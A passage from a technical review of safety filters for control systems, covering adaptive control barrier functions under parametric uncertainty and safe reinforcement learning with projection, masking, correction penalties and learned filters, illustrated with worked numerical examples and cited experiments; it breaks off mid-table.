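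*Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (Kamaldar, 2026) rules out this outcome for a different adaptive filter. Its adaptation rule comes from one function that combines the safety barrier, the control objective and the parameter error. Kamaldar proves that the filter always allows every input that the corresponding worst-case filter allows. In simulations of cruise control, a wheeled robot and a drone flying through a narrow gate, it recovered performance lost with robust filters while staying safe.

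Uncertainty in b has received less attention. According to *Adaptive Safety-Critical Control for a Class of Nonlinear Systems with Parametric Uncertainties* (2023), most adaptive work handles uncertainty only in the part of the dynamics that does not involve the input, although uncertainty in mass or inertia also makes the input's effect uncertain.

### Shrinking the set as data arrive

The third way keeps the worst-case condition but uses set-membership identification to shrink the uncertainty set during operation. Cohen and colleagues prove that a robust control barrier function h for the initial set remains one for every later set, for the same reason that a robust control invariant set stays valid. Lopez and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their margin m, which can shrink as the largest possible error shrinks.

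Continuous time makes the data harder to use, because the model predicts dx/dt and sensors measure x. Differentiating a noisy measurement amplifies the noise. Cohen and colleagues avoid this by integrating the model over a short window, which in the scalar case gives

x(t) − x(t − Δt) = a ∫x ds + b ∫u ds

Every quantity except a and b is now available from recorded states and inputs, so the usual set-membership test applies. Its tolerance has to cover disturbances, noise and errors in the numerical integration.

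If data narrow a to [1.05, 1.15] and b to [0.95, 1.05], the robust limit at x = 1.5 rises from −1.81 to −1.29. The table compares the conditions for positive x, with k = 1 and γ = 1.

| Method | Condition | Knowledge of b | Largest input at x = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case (Cohen and colleagues) | a x + b u ≤ k(D − x) for every pair | range above zero | −1.81 |
| Adaptive (Taylor and Ames) | â x + b u ≤ 0 | exact | −1.65, then lower |
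| Adaptive with margin (Lopez and colleagues) | â x + b u ≤ k(D − x − m) | exact | −1.23, falling to −1.53 |
| Worst case, narrowed set | a x + b u ≤ k(D − x) for every remaining pair | range above zero | −1.29 |

### Buffers based on the tracking error

Shrinking the uncertainty set requires informative data. In *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control (Extended Version)*, Fisher, Autenrieb and Annaswamy (2025) remove the conservatism without such data. They use a reference model, which is a simulated system with known and desirable behaviour, and an adaptive controller that makes the real system follow the model. The safety filter corrects the command sent to the reference model. The real system can leave the safe set only if it strays from the model, so the filter keeps the model's distance from the boundary larger than the size of the tracking error e, the difference between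 the real state and the model's.

In the scalar case with b known, k = 1 and a reference model that decays at a rate of 1, their buffer reduces to

Δ = (|e|/h_m) × Ψ|x|

Here h_m is the model's distance from the limit and Ψ is the largest possible error in â. The second factor, Ψ|x|, is the margin a worst-case filter would add to the estimate. With x = 1.5, a model state of 1.4 and Ψ = 0.2, that margin is 0.3. The buffer is only 0.05 because the tracking error is a sixth of h_m.

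By the theorem, the real state never leaves the safe set and the buffer goes to zero, even if the parameter estimates never converge. Safety requires only that the real system behave like the model along the path it takes, which is possible even with wrong parameters. A constant buffer remains, but the engineer can make it as small as desired.

The method assumes that the unknown parameters are constant, lie in a known convex set and act through the same channels as the inputs. The controller must measure the full state, and the model includes no disturbances or actuator limits. The reference model's initial distance from the boundary must also exceed the initial tracking error.

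A second method covers control inputs whose effects have unknown strength, provided each strength lies between known positive bounds. The filter uses the worst case over the uncertainty set near the boundary of the safe set, treats the system as already behaving like the reference model far from the boundary, and blends the two in between. Fisher and colleagues prove that the system stays safe and that the filter stops using the worst case after a finite time.

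In their simulation, a point mass on a spring and damper follows a target that moves into a round pillar and stops there. The spring constant could be anywhere from 0 to 3 N/m and the damping from 0 to 2 N/(m/s). All four adaptive methods kept the mass from hitting the pillar. The two earlier methods, by Taylor and Ames and by Lopez and colleagues, kept it at a distance that depended on the width of these ranges, while both new methods let it come much closer.

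With the blending method, the command began to jitter at about 12 seconds because the controller updated only 100 times a second and could switch from one extreme to the other within a single update. An unknown mass between 0.5 and 2.5 kg made the jitter worse, and set-membership identification reduced it. The theorems assume a bounded safe set, but the safe set in this test was unbounded, so the results do not test the theorems exactly.

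Autenrieb, Fisher and Annaswamy (2026), in *Robust Safety Filters for Lipschitz-Bounded Adaptive Closed-Loop Systems with Structured Uncertainties*, add an explicit margin to the condition on the reference model:

c₁‖e‖ + c₂‖x‖ + c₃‖r‖

where r is the command. The constants c₂ and c₃ are proportional to assumed bounds on the errors in the adaptive controller's gains. The model is linear, with unknown dynamics and unknown positive input strengths. Because the margin depends on the length of r, the filter solves a second-order cone program. (The paper prints this program with a sign error that would loosen the constraint as r grows.) If the real system starts in the safe set and the command always meets the condition, the theorem keeps it there.

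Only the first term vanishes when the real system follows the model perfectly. The other two remain unless the engineer can justify smaller bounds on the gains, so this filter keeps some of the conservatism that the 2025 method removes.

In simulation, a quadrotor had to fly around a sphere with errors in both its dynamics and its input strengths. Ordinary barrier-function filters, applied to the quadrotor or to its reference model, let it collide. The two earlier adaptive filters kept it safe but made it oscillate, while the new filter gave a smoother path.

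The link between this test and the theorem is weak. The proof assumes that the difference between the two values of dh/dt is at most a constant times the rate at which the tracking error changes. This assumption can fail for a sphere, for instance when the quadrotor follows the model's path at a constant distance behind it. Also, the stated barrier function depends only on position, while the input is an acceleration, so r would not affect dh/dt without an extra step like the one for the car.

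### When no input meets the condition

A worst-case margin can require more input than the actuator can deliver. In the scalar example with inputs limited to ±2, no allowed input satisfies the robust condition with k = 1 above x = 1.57, well below the safety limit of x = 2. Even with the exact parameters, the condition fails above x = 1.90, so 2 − x is not a control barrier function for this actuator.

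One response is to reduce the margin and accept a weaker guarantee. Alan, Molnar and colleagues (2023) quantify how much weaker in *Parameterized Barrier Functions to Guarantee Safety under Uncertainty*. They express many robust filters as a single condition, that the known part of dh/dt minus a margin σ must be at least −α(h). If σ is too small to cover the uncertainty, the filter no longer guarantees h ≥ 0, but it can guarantee h ≥ h* for some negative h*. If σ is larger than necessary, h* is positive and the state stays in a smaller set.

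Suppose a and b are known but a disturbance of up to 0.5 acts on dx/dt. With a margin of σ = 0.3 and k = 1, h can fall to −0.2, so the filter guarantees x ≤ 2.2 instead of x ≤ 2. Raising k to 5 lowers this bound to 2.04. With k = 1, raising σ to 0.8 would keep x below 1.7.

Alan and colleagues demonstrate this on an inverted pendulum pushed by an unknown force. The pendulum left its safe ellipse when the filter assumed half the true maximum force, and stayed well inside when the filter assumed twice that maximum. Their formula and parameters give a guaranteed ellipse about 29% wider than the original in the first case and 19% narrower in the second.

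Errors in a and b can be more damaging because their effect grows with the state and the input. Suppose the filter uses a = 1.1 and b = 1 with no margin, while the true values are 1.3 and 0.8. If the nominal controller keeps pushing toward the limit, the state settles at 4.21 for k = 1 and at 2.23 for k = 5. For k = 0.5, the state grows without bound, so no level set is safe.

The parameterised guarantee also does not extend the actuator's range. Alan and colleagues place no limit on the input, and their theorem still requires an admissible input throughout the new set. In the example with inputs limited to ±2, a larger set makes the problem worse, because holding the state further out takes more force. The set has to shrink instead, with its limit lowered to 0.8 × 2/1.3 = 1.23, the furthest out the actuator can hold the state in the worst case. With the narrower parameter ranges, the limit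 could be 1.65.

Finding such a set by hand is difficult for a system with many states. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Daş, van Wijk and colleagues, 2026) uses a backup controller to define the set. As in the simulated-backup filters described earlier, a state belongs to the set if the predicted path under this controller stays safe and ends in a small backup set. The backup controller's input is then always admissible.

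The prediction may be wrong when parameters are unknown. Daş and colleagues simulate with the current estimate and tighten the limits by a bound on the difference between the predicted and true paths. They use the dual method of Cohen and colleagues to handle uncertainty in the input's effect. The estimator must supply a guaranteed error bound for each parameter, and the backup controller must keep the system in the backup set for every parameter value in the original box.

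Their bound on the path error can be very loose, because it grows exponentially with the length of the simulation even if the backup controller is stable. Suppose the backup controller makes the state decay at a rate of 1 and the parameter error adds at most d to dx/dt. After 3 seconds the true path error is at most 0.95d, but the bound is 19d. The estimate must therefore be very accurate unless the backup controller reaches its set quickly enough to keep the simulation short.

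## Training a policy with the filter in the loop

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy, the rule that picks an input for each state. After every step it receives a reward, a number that scores the step. For a controller that should hold the state near zero with little effort, the reward might be −(x² + u²). The program adjusts the policy to raise the return, the sum of the rewards over a run, usually with later rewards counting for less. To find better inputs, it has to explore, which means trying inputs the current policy would not choose. On a real machine some of these are dangerous, and a safety filter keeps them from reaching the actuator.

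During training, the policy is the nominal controller, and its output is the proposed input. The filter also changes the training data, because the reward results from the applied input, which may differ from the one the policy proposed.

### Replacing, masking or projecting

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) surveys 47 works whose methods guarantee safety during and after training, and sorts them by how they handle unsafe proposed actions.

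Replacement discards the proposal and applies an input that does not depend on it, either a random admissible one or the output of a backup controller. Projection applies the nearest admissible input. Masking restricts the choice in advance, so that the policy can select only admissible inputs. If the policy chooses from a finite list, masking sets the probabilities of the unsafe entries to zero and scales up the rest. For continuous inputs, Krasowski and colleagues propose squeezing the policy's whole output range into the admissible one:

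u = u_min + (v − v_min)(u_max − u_min)/(v_max − v_min)

Here v is the policy's output, which lies between v_min and v_max.

In the worked example with limits of ±2, the admissible interval at x = 3 is [−3.917, −2.375]. The table shows what each method does with three proposals if the policy's range is −5 to 5 and the backup controller is the midpoint controller u = −1.1x.

| Method | −1.0 becomes | −1.8 becomes | −3.0 becomes |
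|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | −2.375 | −2.375 | −3.0 |
| Replacement, random | anything in the interval | anything in the interval | −3.0 |
| Replacement, backup | −3.3 | −3.3 | −3.0 |
| Masking by rescaling | −3.30 | −3.42 | −3.61 |

Rescaling maps different proposals to different safe inputs, but it also changes proposals that were already safe. With several inputs, it requires a box-shaped admissible set, and Krasowski and colleagues know of no efficient general method for other shapes.

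The methods also differ in which inputs the system tries. If a policy proposes values around −1.8 with some random noise, projection changes nearly all of them to exactly −2.375, so the program learns little about the inside of the interval. Random replacement samples the whole interval evenly.

Krasowski and colleagues compared the methods on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum upright and holding a quadrotor at a fixed point while disturbances push it around in a vertical plane. They trained five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each, for 60,000 steps on the pendulum and 200,000 on the quadrotor. All methods used the same robust control invariant set to define safety, so differences in the results come from the correction.

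No filtered run violated a constraint, whereas the unfiltered algorithms still violated constraints after training had converged. On the quadrotor, random replacement earned a higher average reward than projection or masking and intervened much less often. The filtered policies started with higher rewards than the unfiltered ones and converged at least as fast.

Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless the engineer already has a barrier function or a predictive controller to build it from, partly because small numerical errors can leave the optimiser without a solution, and partly because projection puts the system on the edge of what is allowed, which often leaves few admissible inputs at the next step. A scalar filter avoids the numerical problem because it clips with two formulas and needs no optimiser, but it still puts the system on that edge. Their ranking of methods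 comes from two tasks in which the system only has to stay near one point, where an input from well inside the admissible set would probably work too. The ranking may not hold for a robot whose best path runs close to an obstacle.

### What clipping hides from the learner

At x = 3, the filter clips the proposals −1.8 and −1.0 to −2.375. If the true parameters are a = 1.1 and b = 1, both proposals lead to an expected next state of 0.925. With a reward of −(x² + u²), both earn −14.64. The data don't distinguish them, although −1.8 was much closer to being admissible. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing.

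Aliasing matters because most algorithms improve a policy by following a gradient. Suppose the policy is u = −Kx. At x = 3, it proposes −1.8 for K = 0.6 and −1.0 for K = 0.33, but the filter changes the input to −2.375 for any K below 0.79. A small change in K within that range therefore changes neither the executed input nor the reward, so the gradient at this state is zero.

Whether the zero gradient does harm depends on where the best input lies. With the reward −(x² + u²), the best input for the true system is about −2.11. The filter excludes it, and the best input still available is −2.375. Since the filter clips every proposal above −2.375 to that value, the zero gradient does no harm here. If the reward is −x² alone, the best input is −3.3, which brings the expected state to zero and lies inside the interval. But if a policy proposes −1.8, the gradient at this state is zero and does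 not move the policy toward that stronger input.

Random exploration can reveal it. If the policy adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, about 3% of its proposals around −1.8 fall inside the interval, where rewards do differ. Around −1.0, only about two in a million do. A policy that has drifted far from the admissible interval may therefore take very long to return. (In practice the same network parameters determine the input in every state, so data from other states can also move it.)

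With several inputs, projection hides only part of the change. In the example of two heaters whose total must not exceed 1 kW, the filter turns both (1, 1) and (1.2, 1.2) into (0.5, 0.5). The program cannot learn from a change in the total, but it can still learn how to split the power. In general, the derivative of the projection onto a half-space with normal vector g is

I − g gᵀ/‖g‖²

where I is the identity matrix. This removes the component of any change along g and keeps the rest. At a corner where two limits meet, two components disappear, and for two inputs nothing is left.

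### Filter in the environment or in the policy

Many algorithms train two networks. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates the return Q that follows if the system receives a given input in a given state. For a deterministic policy, which gives exactly one input per state, the program changes a policy parameter θ in proportion to

(dQ/du) × (du/dθ)

An engineer can add the filter to an actor-critic algorithm in two places. If the filter is part of the environment, the learning algorithm does not change. The critic takes the proposed input, and the filter is one more unknown part of the system. If the filter is part of the policy, the critic takes the executed input, and the program differentiates through the filter. The policy gradient then includes the filter's derivative as a third factor, alongside the derivatives of the critic and the policy.

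For an inadmissible scalar proposal, the exact gradient is zero in both arrangements. With the filter in the environment, Q is the same for every proposal above −2.375, so dQ/du is zero. With the filter in the policy, Q can have a nonzero slope at −2.375, but the chain rule multiplies that slope by the derivative of the clipping, which is zero.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the optimal return is the same whether the filter is part of the environment or part of the policy, but training differs in practice. With the filter in the environment, the true Q is flat across inputs that are clipped to the same value. An approximate critic usually has some slope there, which can move the policy back toward the admissible set. If the filter is inside the policy, its derivative for clipped inputs is exactly zero however inaccurate the critic is, so aliasing should do more damage.

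The distinction doesn't matter for some algorithms with stochastic policies, which draw each input from a probability distribution. Advantage actor-critic (A2C), for example, raises the probability of a proposal if the rewards after it were better than expected. Its critic evaluates only states, so A2C never differentiates Q with respect to the input. Markgraf and colleagues show that, from the same starting point, every update of such an algorithm is identical in both arrangements.

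### Recording the proposed or the executed input

After each step the program stores the state, an input, the reward and the next state. If the filter has intervened, the program could store either the input the policy proposed or the input that was executed. Krasowski and colleagues compare storing the proposed input, storing the proposed input with a penalty subtracted from the reward, storing the executed input, and storing two records, one with each input.

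Storing the executed input correctly records how the system responds, but the critic then receives no data about the proposed input of −1.8, so its estimate for that proposal is extrapolated. Storing the proposal gives the correct return for a policy that will always run with this filter. The safe Q-learning method with the action governor, described earlier, stored the proposal.

The choice between learning from proposed and executed inputs also depends on the algorithm. On-policy algorithms assume that the current policy produced all the inputs in the data, and executed inputs break this assumption. Off-policy algorithms can learn from inputs of any origin. In the pendulum experiments with projection, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common on-policy algorithm, was trained in a version with a finite list of inputs. After PPO learned from executed inputs, the filter still had to correct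 the policy at 28% of steps, and the average reward was −0.52. After it learned from proposals, the filter corrected 3% of steps, and the average reward was −0.15. TD3, an off-policy algorithm with a deterministic policy, learned from executed inputs without trouble and needed no corrections afterwards.

In the quadrotor task, training on the executed inputs improved learning with projection and worsened it with replacement, averaged over all five algorithms. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that this is because replacement changes the input more, so the policy is less likely to have produced the executed input itself.

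### Penalties for being corrected

The usual remedy for aliasing is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervenes. In most recent work the penalty is proportional to the squared size of the correction:

w (v − u)²

Here v is the proposal, u is the executed input and w is a weight that the engineer chooses. At x = 3, the penalty is 0.33w for a proposal of −1.8 and 1.89w for −1.0, so it distinguishes the two proposals, and reducing it moves the proposal toward the interval. A constant penalty is simpler, but it treats both proposals the same and helps only when exploration reaches an admissible input. Still, in Krasowski and colleagues' quadrotor experiments, a constant penalty gave the highest rewards and the fewest interventions for both replacement and projection. With it, the filtered policies outperformed the average unfiltered one.

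In principle, penalizing the filter's corrections does not change the best achievable return. For any policy that relies on corrections, another policy can propose the corrected inputs directly, which moves the system in the same way and incurs no penalty.

This argument fails if the policy is noisy. Suppose the best input is exactly −2.375 and the policy proposes it with noise of standard deviation 0.3. Half the proposals are then inadmissible, and the average penalty is 0.045w. The program can reduce the penalty by moving the average proposal further inside the interval, but this makes the input worse. A large w therefore produces a policy that stays away from the limits even when the best behaviour is right next to them.

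A filter built on an uncertainty set can also teach the policy to avoid inputs that are safe for the true system. If a = 1.1 and b = 1, for example, the proposal −1.8 is safe, and training penalizes the policy for it only because the engineer does not know a and b well. If data later shrink the uncertainty set, the filter will allow −1.8, but the policy will already have learned to avoid it and will need further training to start using it.

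With the filter inside the policy, a penalty in the reward does not help a deterministic policy, because the filter's zero derivative still blocks the penalty's gradient. Earlier work adds the squared correction directly to the policy loss. This pushes a proposal to the edge of the admissible set but never into the interior, and it counts only the present correction. Markgraf and colleagues instead train a second critic to estimate the sum of all future penalties for a given proposal. The critic's gradient bypasses the filter and can also steer the policy away from states that will need corrections later.

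### Comparing the two arrangements

Markgraf and colleagues tested these variants on four simulated tasks. Two involved balancing, one with a pendulum and the other with a quadrotor. In the third, a point mass had to reach a goal with an obstacle always in the way. In the fourth, a controller ran a building's heat pump and battery to keep the temperature near its target at low cost. They trained each variant seven times and tried four penalty weights between 0.1 and 2. The table gives the average returns for TD3, with the best weight for each variant. Values closer to zero are better.

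| Task | In environment | In environment, with penalty | In policy | In policy, with distance loss | In policy, with penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without any remedy, putting the filter in the environment worked better than putting it in the policy on three of the four tasks, as the theory predicts. Several runs with the filter in the policy never converged. With a remedy, the filter in the policy matched or beat the filter in the environment. But the results vary a lot, with standard deviations often around half the average. The paper also reports identical building-energy results for the distance loss under A2C and TD3, so one set is probably a copying error.

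The penalty was less reliable than the survey's results suggest. With the filter in the environment, it lowered the pendulum and building-energy returns at every weight. A weight of 2, for example, lowered the pendulum return from −11.5 to −45.5. The penalty had both its best and worst effects with A2C. With that algorithm, a weight of 0.5 raised the pendulum return from −177 to −25, but on the navigation task, where the shortest safe path passes close to an obstacle, a weight of 2 lowered the return from −19 to −56 and raised the number of corrections per run from 57 to 100.

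Training by differentiating through the filter took about 3.6 times as long as training with the filter in the environment on the navigation task, and 9 to 12.5 times as long on the quadrotor and building-energy tasks. Clipping a single input would avoid nearly all of this slowdown, because the clip's derivative is 1 inside the interval and 0 outside. For high-dimensional systems, *FAITH* (2026) replaces the projection with a learned network.

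### Training with and without a filter

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues asked whether to train a policy with the filter if the filter will be used in operation anyway. They changed the training in three ways: the filter corrected every input, the reward included a penalty proportional to the squared correction, and each run started from a state in which the filter could find a safe plan.

The task was to fly a simulated quadrotor around a figure of eight in five seconds. The permitted region was 5% smaller than the figure, so perfect tracking would have broken the limits. The experiment used PPO and a predictive safety filter, and the highest possible return was 250. Each variant was trained five times and tested with the filter on, from 100 safe starting states.

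Policies trained without any of the changes reached an average return of 200. Adding a well-chosen penalty for breaking the limits raised this to 210, and training with all three changes gave 214. The filter improved the final return by 7% over the plain baseline but by only 2% over the baseline with the penalty. It also made the inputs much smoother, and they changed less than half as fast as the plain baseline's.

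The filter had a larger effect on training itself. The plain baseline broke the limits at 83% of training steps, and the filtered version at 0.2%. The remaining violations occurred because Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues had softened the limits so that the optimiser always had a solution. The filtered version also needed 2.5 times fewer steps to pass a return of 200. But each step took five times as long to compute, so training in a fast simulator took about twice the computing time. The reduction in steps matters more on real hardware, where collecting experience is slow and crashes are expensive.

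Some of this gain came from the safe starting states rather than from correcting inputs. In separate tests of each change, these states alone sped up learning and raised the final return considerably.

They then trained policies in a more detailed simulation and flew each one five times on a small real quadrotor. The plain baseline scored 264 out of a possible 375, a baseline with a penalty for violations scored 312, and the best filtered version scored 316. The difference between the last two is no larger than the spread between flights, so the penalty worked about as well as the filter on this simpler task.

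### Does the best filtered policy lose anything?

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that an ideal filter does not limit the return a policy can achieve. The paper compares two problems. In the first, the policy must maximise the expected return while avoiding failure states with probability 1. In the second, the policy may propose any action, and the filter corrects it before the system moves.

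Their ideal filter starts from the system's largest control invariant set, written Ω*. In each state, an input is safe if every next state that has any chance of occurring lies in Ω*. The filter is perfect if it has two properties:

- whatever the policy proposes, the executed input is safe,
- if the proposal is already safe, the filter leaves it unchanged.

The theorem also assumes that training starts inside Ω*, that rewards are bounded, and that the system, the reward and the filter do not change over time.

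The proof compares the equations for the best achievable return V(x) in the two problems. In the constrained problem,

V(x) = max over safe u of [ r(x, u) + γ E V(x′) ]

where r is the reward, x′ is the next state, E denotes the expected value, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. In the filtered problem, the maximum runs over all proposals v, and the filtered input φ(x, v) takes the place of u. By the first property, φ(x, v) is always a safe input. By the second, every safe input is available, because the policy only has to propose it. The two maxima therefore run over the same set of executed inputs, and the equations are identical. Because γ is below 1, such an equation has only one bounded solution, so the best returns are equal.

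If a policy's return is within ε of the best in the filtered problem, then its return when run with the same filter is therefore also within ε of the best safe policy's. The proof doesn't depend on how far the executed input is from the proposed one, so it applies equally to projection, replacement and switching to a backup controller. The differences between these methods can affect only how well and how fast an algorithm learns.

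Under the theorem, an algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges on the filtered one, provided that its conditions on exploration still hold. The theorem does not remove the problem of aliasing. Convergence proofs exist for small tables of states and inputs, but generally not for deterministic neural network policies. Some of Markgraf and colleagues' runs failed to converge even though the optimal return was the same.

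Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a small two-wheeled vehicle in Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated tasks. In one task the vehicle had to reach a goal without touching any of four pillars or a wall, and in the other it had to drive quickly around a circle inside a square wall. Both filters switched to a learned backup policy. One simulated up to 100 steps of the backup policy before accepting a proposal, and the other used a learned estimate of whether the state was safe.

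The simulating filter had no violations in any of its five training runs per task. The filter with the learned estimate had some, but fewer than two baselines without a filter. These counts cover only the training of the task policy, which took 100,000 to 150,000 steps, and the backup policy had already trained for two million steps in the simulator. Both filtered policies matched the final return of soft actor-critic trained without a filter, and on the circle task the simulating filter led to a clearly higher return and faster learning. Neither filter was perfect in the theorem's sense, so the results show that a good approximation can be enough on these tasks.

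### A filter built on an uncertainty set

A filter that is safe for every a and b in an uncertainty set has the first property of a perfect filter, as long as the set contains the true pair and an admissible input always exists. It lacks the second property because it also changes some proposals that are safe for the true system, so the theorem as stated does not cover it.

The filter always outputs an admissible input and leaves admissible inputs unchanged, so the best return with the filter equals that of the best policy that respects the whole uncertainty set. This return may still be lower than that of the best policy that is safe for the true system, and more training can't remove the difference while the set stays the same.

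The loss can be small. In the earlier cost example with a normal disturbance of standard deviation 1, a filter built with the exact values of a and b almost never corrects the best unconstrained controller. The filter for the original box corrects it whenever the state is more than 2.71 from zero, which happens at about 1.3% of steps. These corrections add roughly 0.007 to the cost per step, or 0.4%. Because the total loss grows in proportion to time, reaching about 7,000 after a million steps, the regret bounds for learning controllers require the uncertainty set to shrink. The loss per step is larger if the box is wider or if the best behaviour stays close to a limit.

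Shrinking the uncertainty set during training breaks a different assumption, that the filter is fixed. The same proposed input in the same state has different consequences early and late in training, and the convergence result applies only once the set stops changing. Updating the set rarely, as in Schiffer and Janson's doubling rounds, at least gives the algorithm long periods with a fixed filter.

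A filter of this kind rejects no input unnecessarily if a and b can take new values anywhere in the box at every step and its safe set is the largest robust control invariant set. Any pair in the box could then occur, so an input is safe only if it is safe for every pair. Unnecessary rejections arise when the true parameters are fixed but unknown.

### A policy that relies on its filter

Oh and colleagues' guarantee covers the policy and the filter together. Without a penalty, training does not push a policy to be safe on its own. At x = 3, a policy that proposes −1.0 receives the same rewards as one that proposes −1.8. Without the filter, and with true parameters a = 1.1 and b = 1, the first policy sends the system to an expected state of 2.3, which is outside the limits, and the second sends it to 1.5.

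Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured the effect by switching the filter off after training. The table shows the average returns, out of 250, in the simulated figure-of-eight task.

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| no filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| filter, correction penalty 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| filter, correction penalty 1 | 214 | 31 |
| filter, correction penalty 10 | 211 | 211 |
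| filter, correction penalty 100 | 202 | 202 |

With a penalty weight of 1, the policy that did best with the filter could barely fly the course without it. A weight of 10 removed this dependence but lowered the return by about 2%, and the results without the filter varied widely. Without the filter, every version broke the limits at least sometimes. The policy trained without a filter did better when the filter was removed because it could then fly the whole figure, including the part outside the permitted region.

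*CBF-RL* (2025) found the same dependence on the filter in a simulated agent that had to reach a goal among obstacles. The filter was based on a control barrier function. A policy trained with the filter alone did well while the filter was active and much worse without it. In one test environment, only the policy trained with both the filter and a safety term in the reward reached the goal with the filter off.

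Relying on the filter can also hurt performance while the filter is running. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) considers policies trained to copy recorded demonstrations. If such a policy often produces unsafe inputs, the filter is active most of the time, and because the filter does not account for the task, the system can drift far from the demonstrated behaviour. The paper proposes projecting the policy's outputs during training and then training the policy to reproduce the projected values.

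A policy can also rely on the filter's exact bounds. Suppose two policies propose −1.8 and −1.0 at x = 3, and the filter clips both to −2.375 throughout training. New data then narrow the uncertainty set to the smaller one from the worked example, which raises the largest admissible input to −1.526. The first policy now executes −1.8 and the second −1.526. Both inputs are safe, but with the reward −(x² + u²), −1.526 is worse than −2.375. Narrowing the uncertainty set can therefore lower the return until the policy has trained with the new bounds.

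## Filters learned from data without a bounded model

Most of the filters described so far need an equation of motion whose parameters lie in known ranges. For a walking robot, or a machine controlled from camera images alone, an engineer may have only recordings of states, inputs and what happened next. Researchers have therefore trained filters directly on such recordings.

### The 2018 safety layer

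Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, had machines such as data-centre cooling units in mind. Operators of these machines have logs of past operation but often cannot write down the rules that produced them. The filter, called a safety layer, does not model the whole system. It predicts only the quantities that must stay below a limit, such as a temperature. For one such quantity c, the prediction is

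c(t+1) ≈ c(t) + g(x)·u

A neural network takes the state x and outputs the vector g, which gives the effect of each input on c. This effect can depend on the state in complicated ways but is always linear in the input. Training minimises the squared difference between the predicted and recorded values of c(t+1).

With a limit C, the requirement g·u ≤ C − c is a half-space, so the projection onto a half-space gives the correction. For each constraint i and the proposal v, the layer computes

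λᵢ = max(0, (gᵢ·v + cᵢ − Cᵢ)/‖gᵢ‖²)

and applies u = v − λⱼgⱼ, where j is the constraint with the largest λ.

The formula assumes that at most one constraint limits the corrected input. Dalal and colleagues consider this reasonable for a robot among obstacles, because only one obstacle is nearest at a time. For two walls, they suggest using only the distance to the nearer one.

The rule for choosing j also requires the constraints to have similar scales. Suppose two heaters must satisfy u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1 and 0.1u₁ + 0.1u₂ ≤ 0.15. For the proposal (1, 1), the values of λ are 0.5 and 2.5, so the layer enforces the second constraint and applies (0.75, 0.75), which violates the first. Choosing the constraint with the longest correction, λᵢ‖gᵢ‖, would avoid this.

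A more serious weakness is that the model has no term for changes without any input. In the heated room at 18 °C, it would predict 18 °C for the next hour with the heating off, so the filter would allow a proposal that lets the temperature fall to 16.6 °C. Dalal and colleagues allow for inertia by starting corrections some distance before the real limit.

The layer was tested on four simulated tasks. In two, a ball had to follow a moving target without leaving a line segment or a cube. In the other two, a spaceship had to reach a target without touching the walls. A network with 10 hidden neurons was enough for each constraint, after training on 1,000 episodes of random inputs per task. With the layer, the learning controller never broke a limit in 10 training runs per task. Without it, many episodes ended in a violation, even with a tuned penalty near the walls, and the spaceship controller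 never learned the task.

The count of zero violations excludes the random episodes, which ended whenever the system broke a limit. It also depends on what those episodes contained. When Dalal and colleagues applied a single random input throughout each episode, the network predicted more accurately but the filter worked worse. A low prediction error on recorded data is therefore weak evidence that a filter is safe.

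### A critic and a correction network

The safety layer checks one step ahead, so it can allow an input that makes a later violation unavoidable. *FAITH* instead estimates the input's long-term effect. The engineer supplies a harm function h(x), which is positive when the system breaks a constraint and larger for worse violations. The method needs no equations of motion, but it needs an environment to train in, and the experiments used a simulator. It trains three parts together.

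1. A safety critic Q(x, u) estimates the lowest peak harm that is still achievable after input u. If x′ is the next state, the exact value is the larger of h(x) and the lowest Q(x′, u′) over all next inputs u′. A second network, the backup actor, learns which input has the lowest Q.
2. A filter network receives the state and the proposal v and outputs the applied input u. Its training minimises ‖u − v‖² + ρ max(0, Q(x, u) + δ), where δ is a safety margin and ρ a weight.
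3. The task policy trains on the filtered system and receives only the task reward.

The weight ρ has to be large because the second term is a penalty, not a hard constraint. In the worked example at x = 3, the worst-case expected state exceeds the upper limit by 1.9 + 0.8u. If this excess replaces Q and the margin is zero, the best output for the proposal −1.8 is −1.8 − 0.4ρ, until ρ is large enough for the output to reach the admissible input −2.375. With ρ = 0.5, the filter would apply −2, which is unsafe. Reaching −2.375 requires a ρ of at least 1.44.

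If no input meets the safety condition, a projection has no solution, but the penalty is still lower for less harmful inputs. A perfectly trained filter network would then choose an input whose predicted peak harm is within d²/ρ of the lowest possible, where d is the largest distance between two allowed inputs. The method therefore needs no separate backup controller at run time.

In one test with a known exact solution, a point moves along a line and must stay within 1 of the centre, but it is rewarded for moving toward 2. The filtered policy stayed safe from every start where safety was possible, and its return was −220.6, against −219.4 for the exact solution. With a quarter of the usual maximum ρ, almost every run broke the limit. In a simulated driving task, FAITH had no violations, while all four types of method it was compared with had some.

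The largest test used a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, which had to keep its whole body out of zones representing people. It walked in both tasks, and in one it was also pushed at the start. The comparison filter used a control barrier function with rate constant k and a simple model in which the robot's base moves at any commanded velocity. Each figure comes from 4,096 episodes.

| Controller | Safe when walking | Return when walking | Safe when pushed | Return when pushed |
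|---|---|---|---|---|
| no filter | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123 |
| barrier filter, k = 0 | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% | 116 |
| barrier filter, k = 0.1 | 99.95% | 2,182 | 83.35% | 116 |
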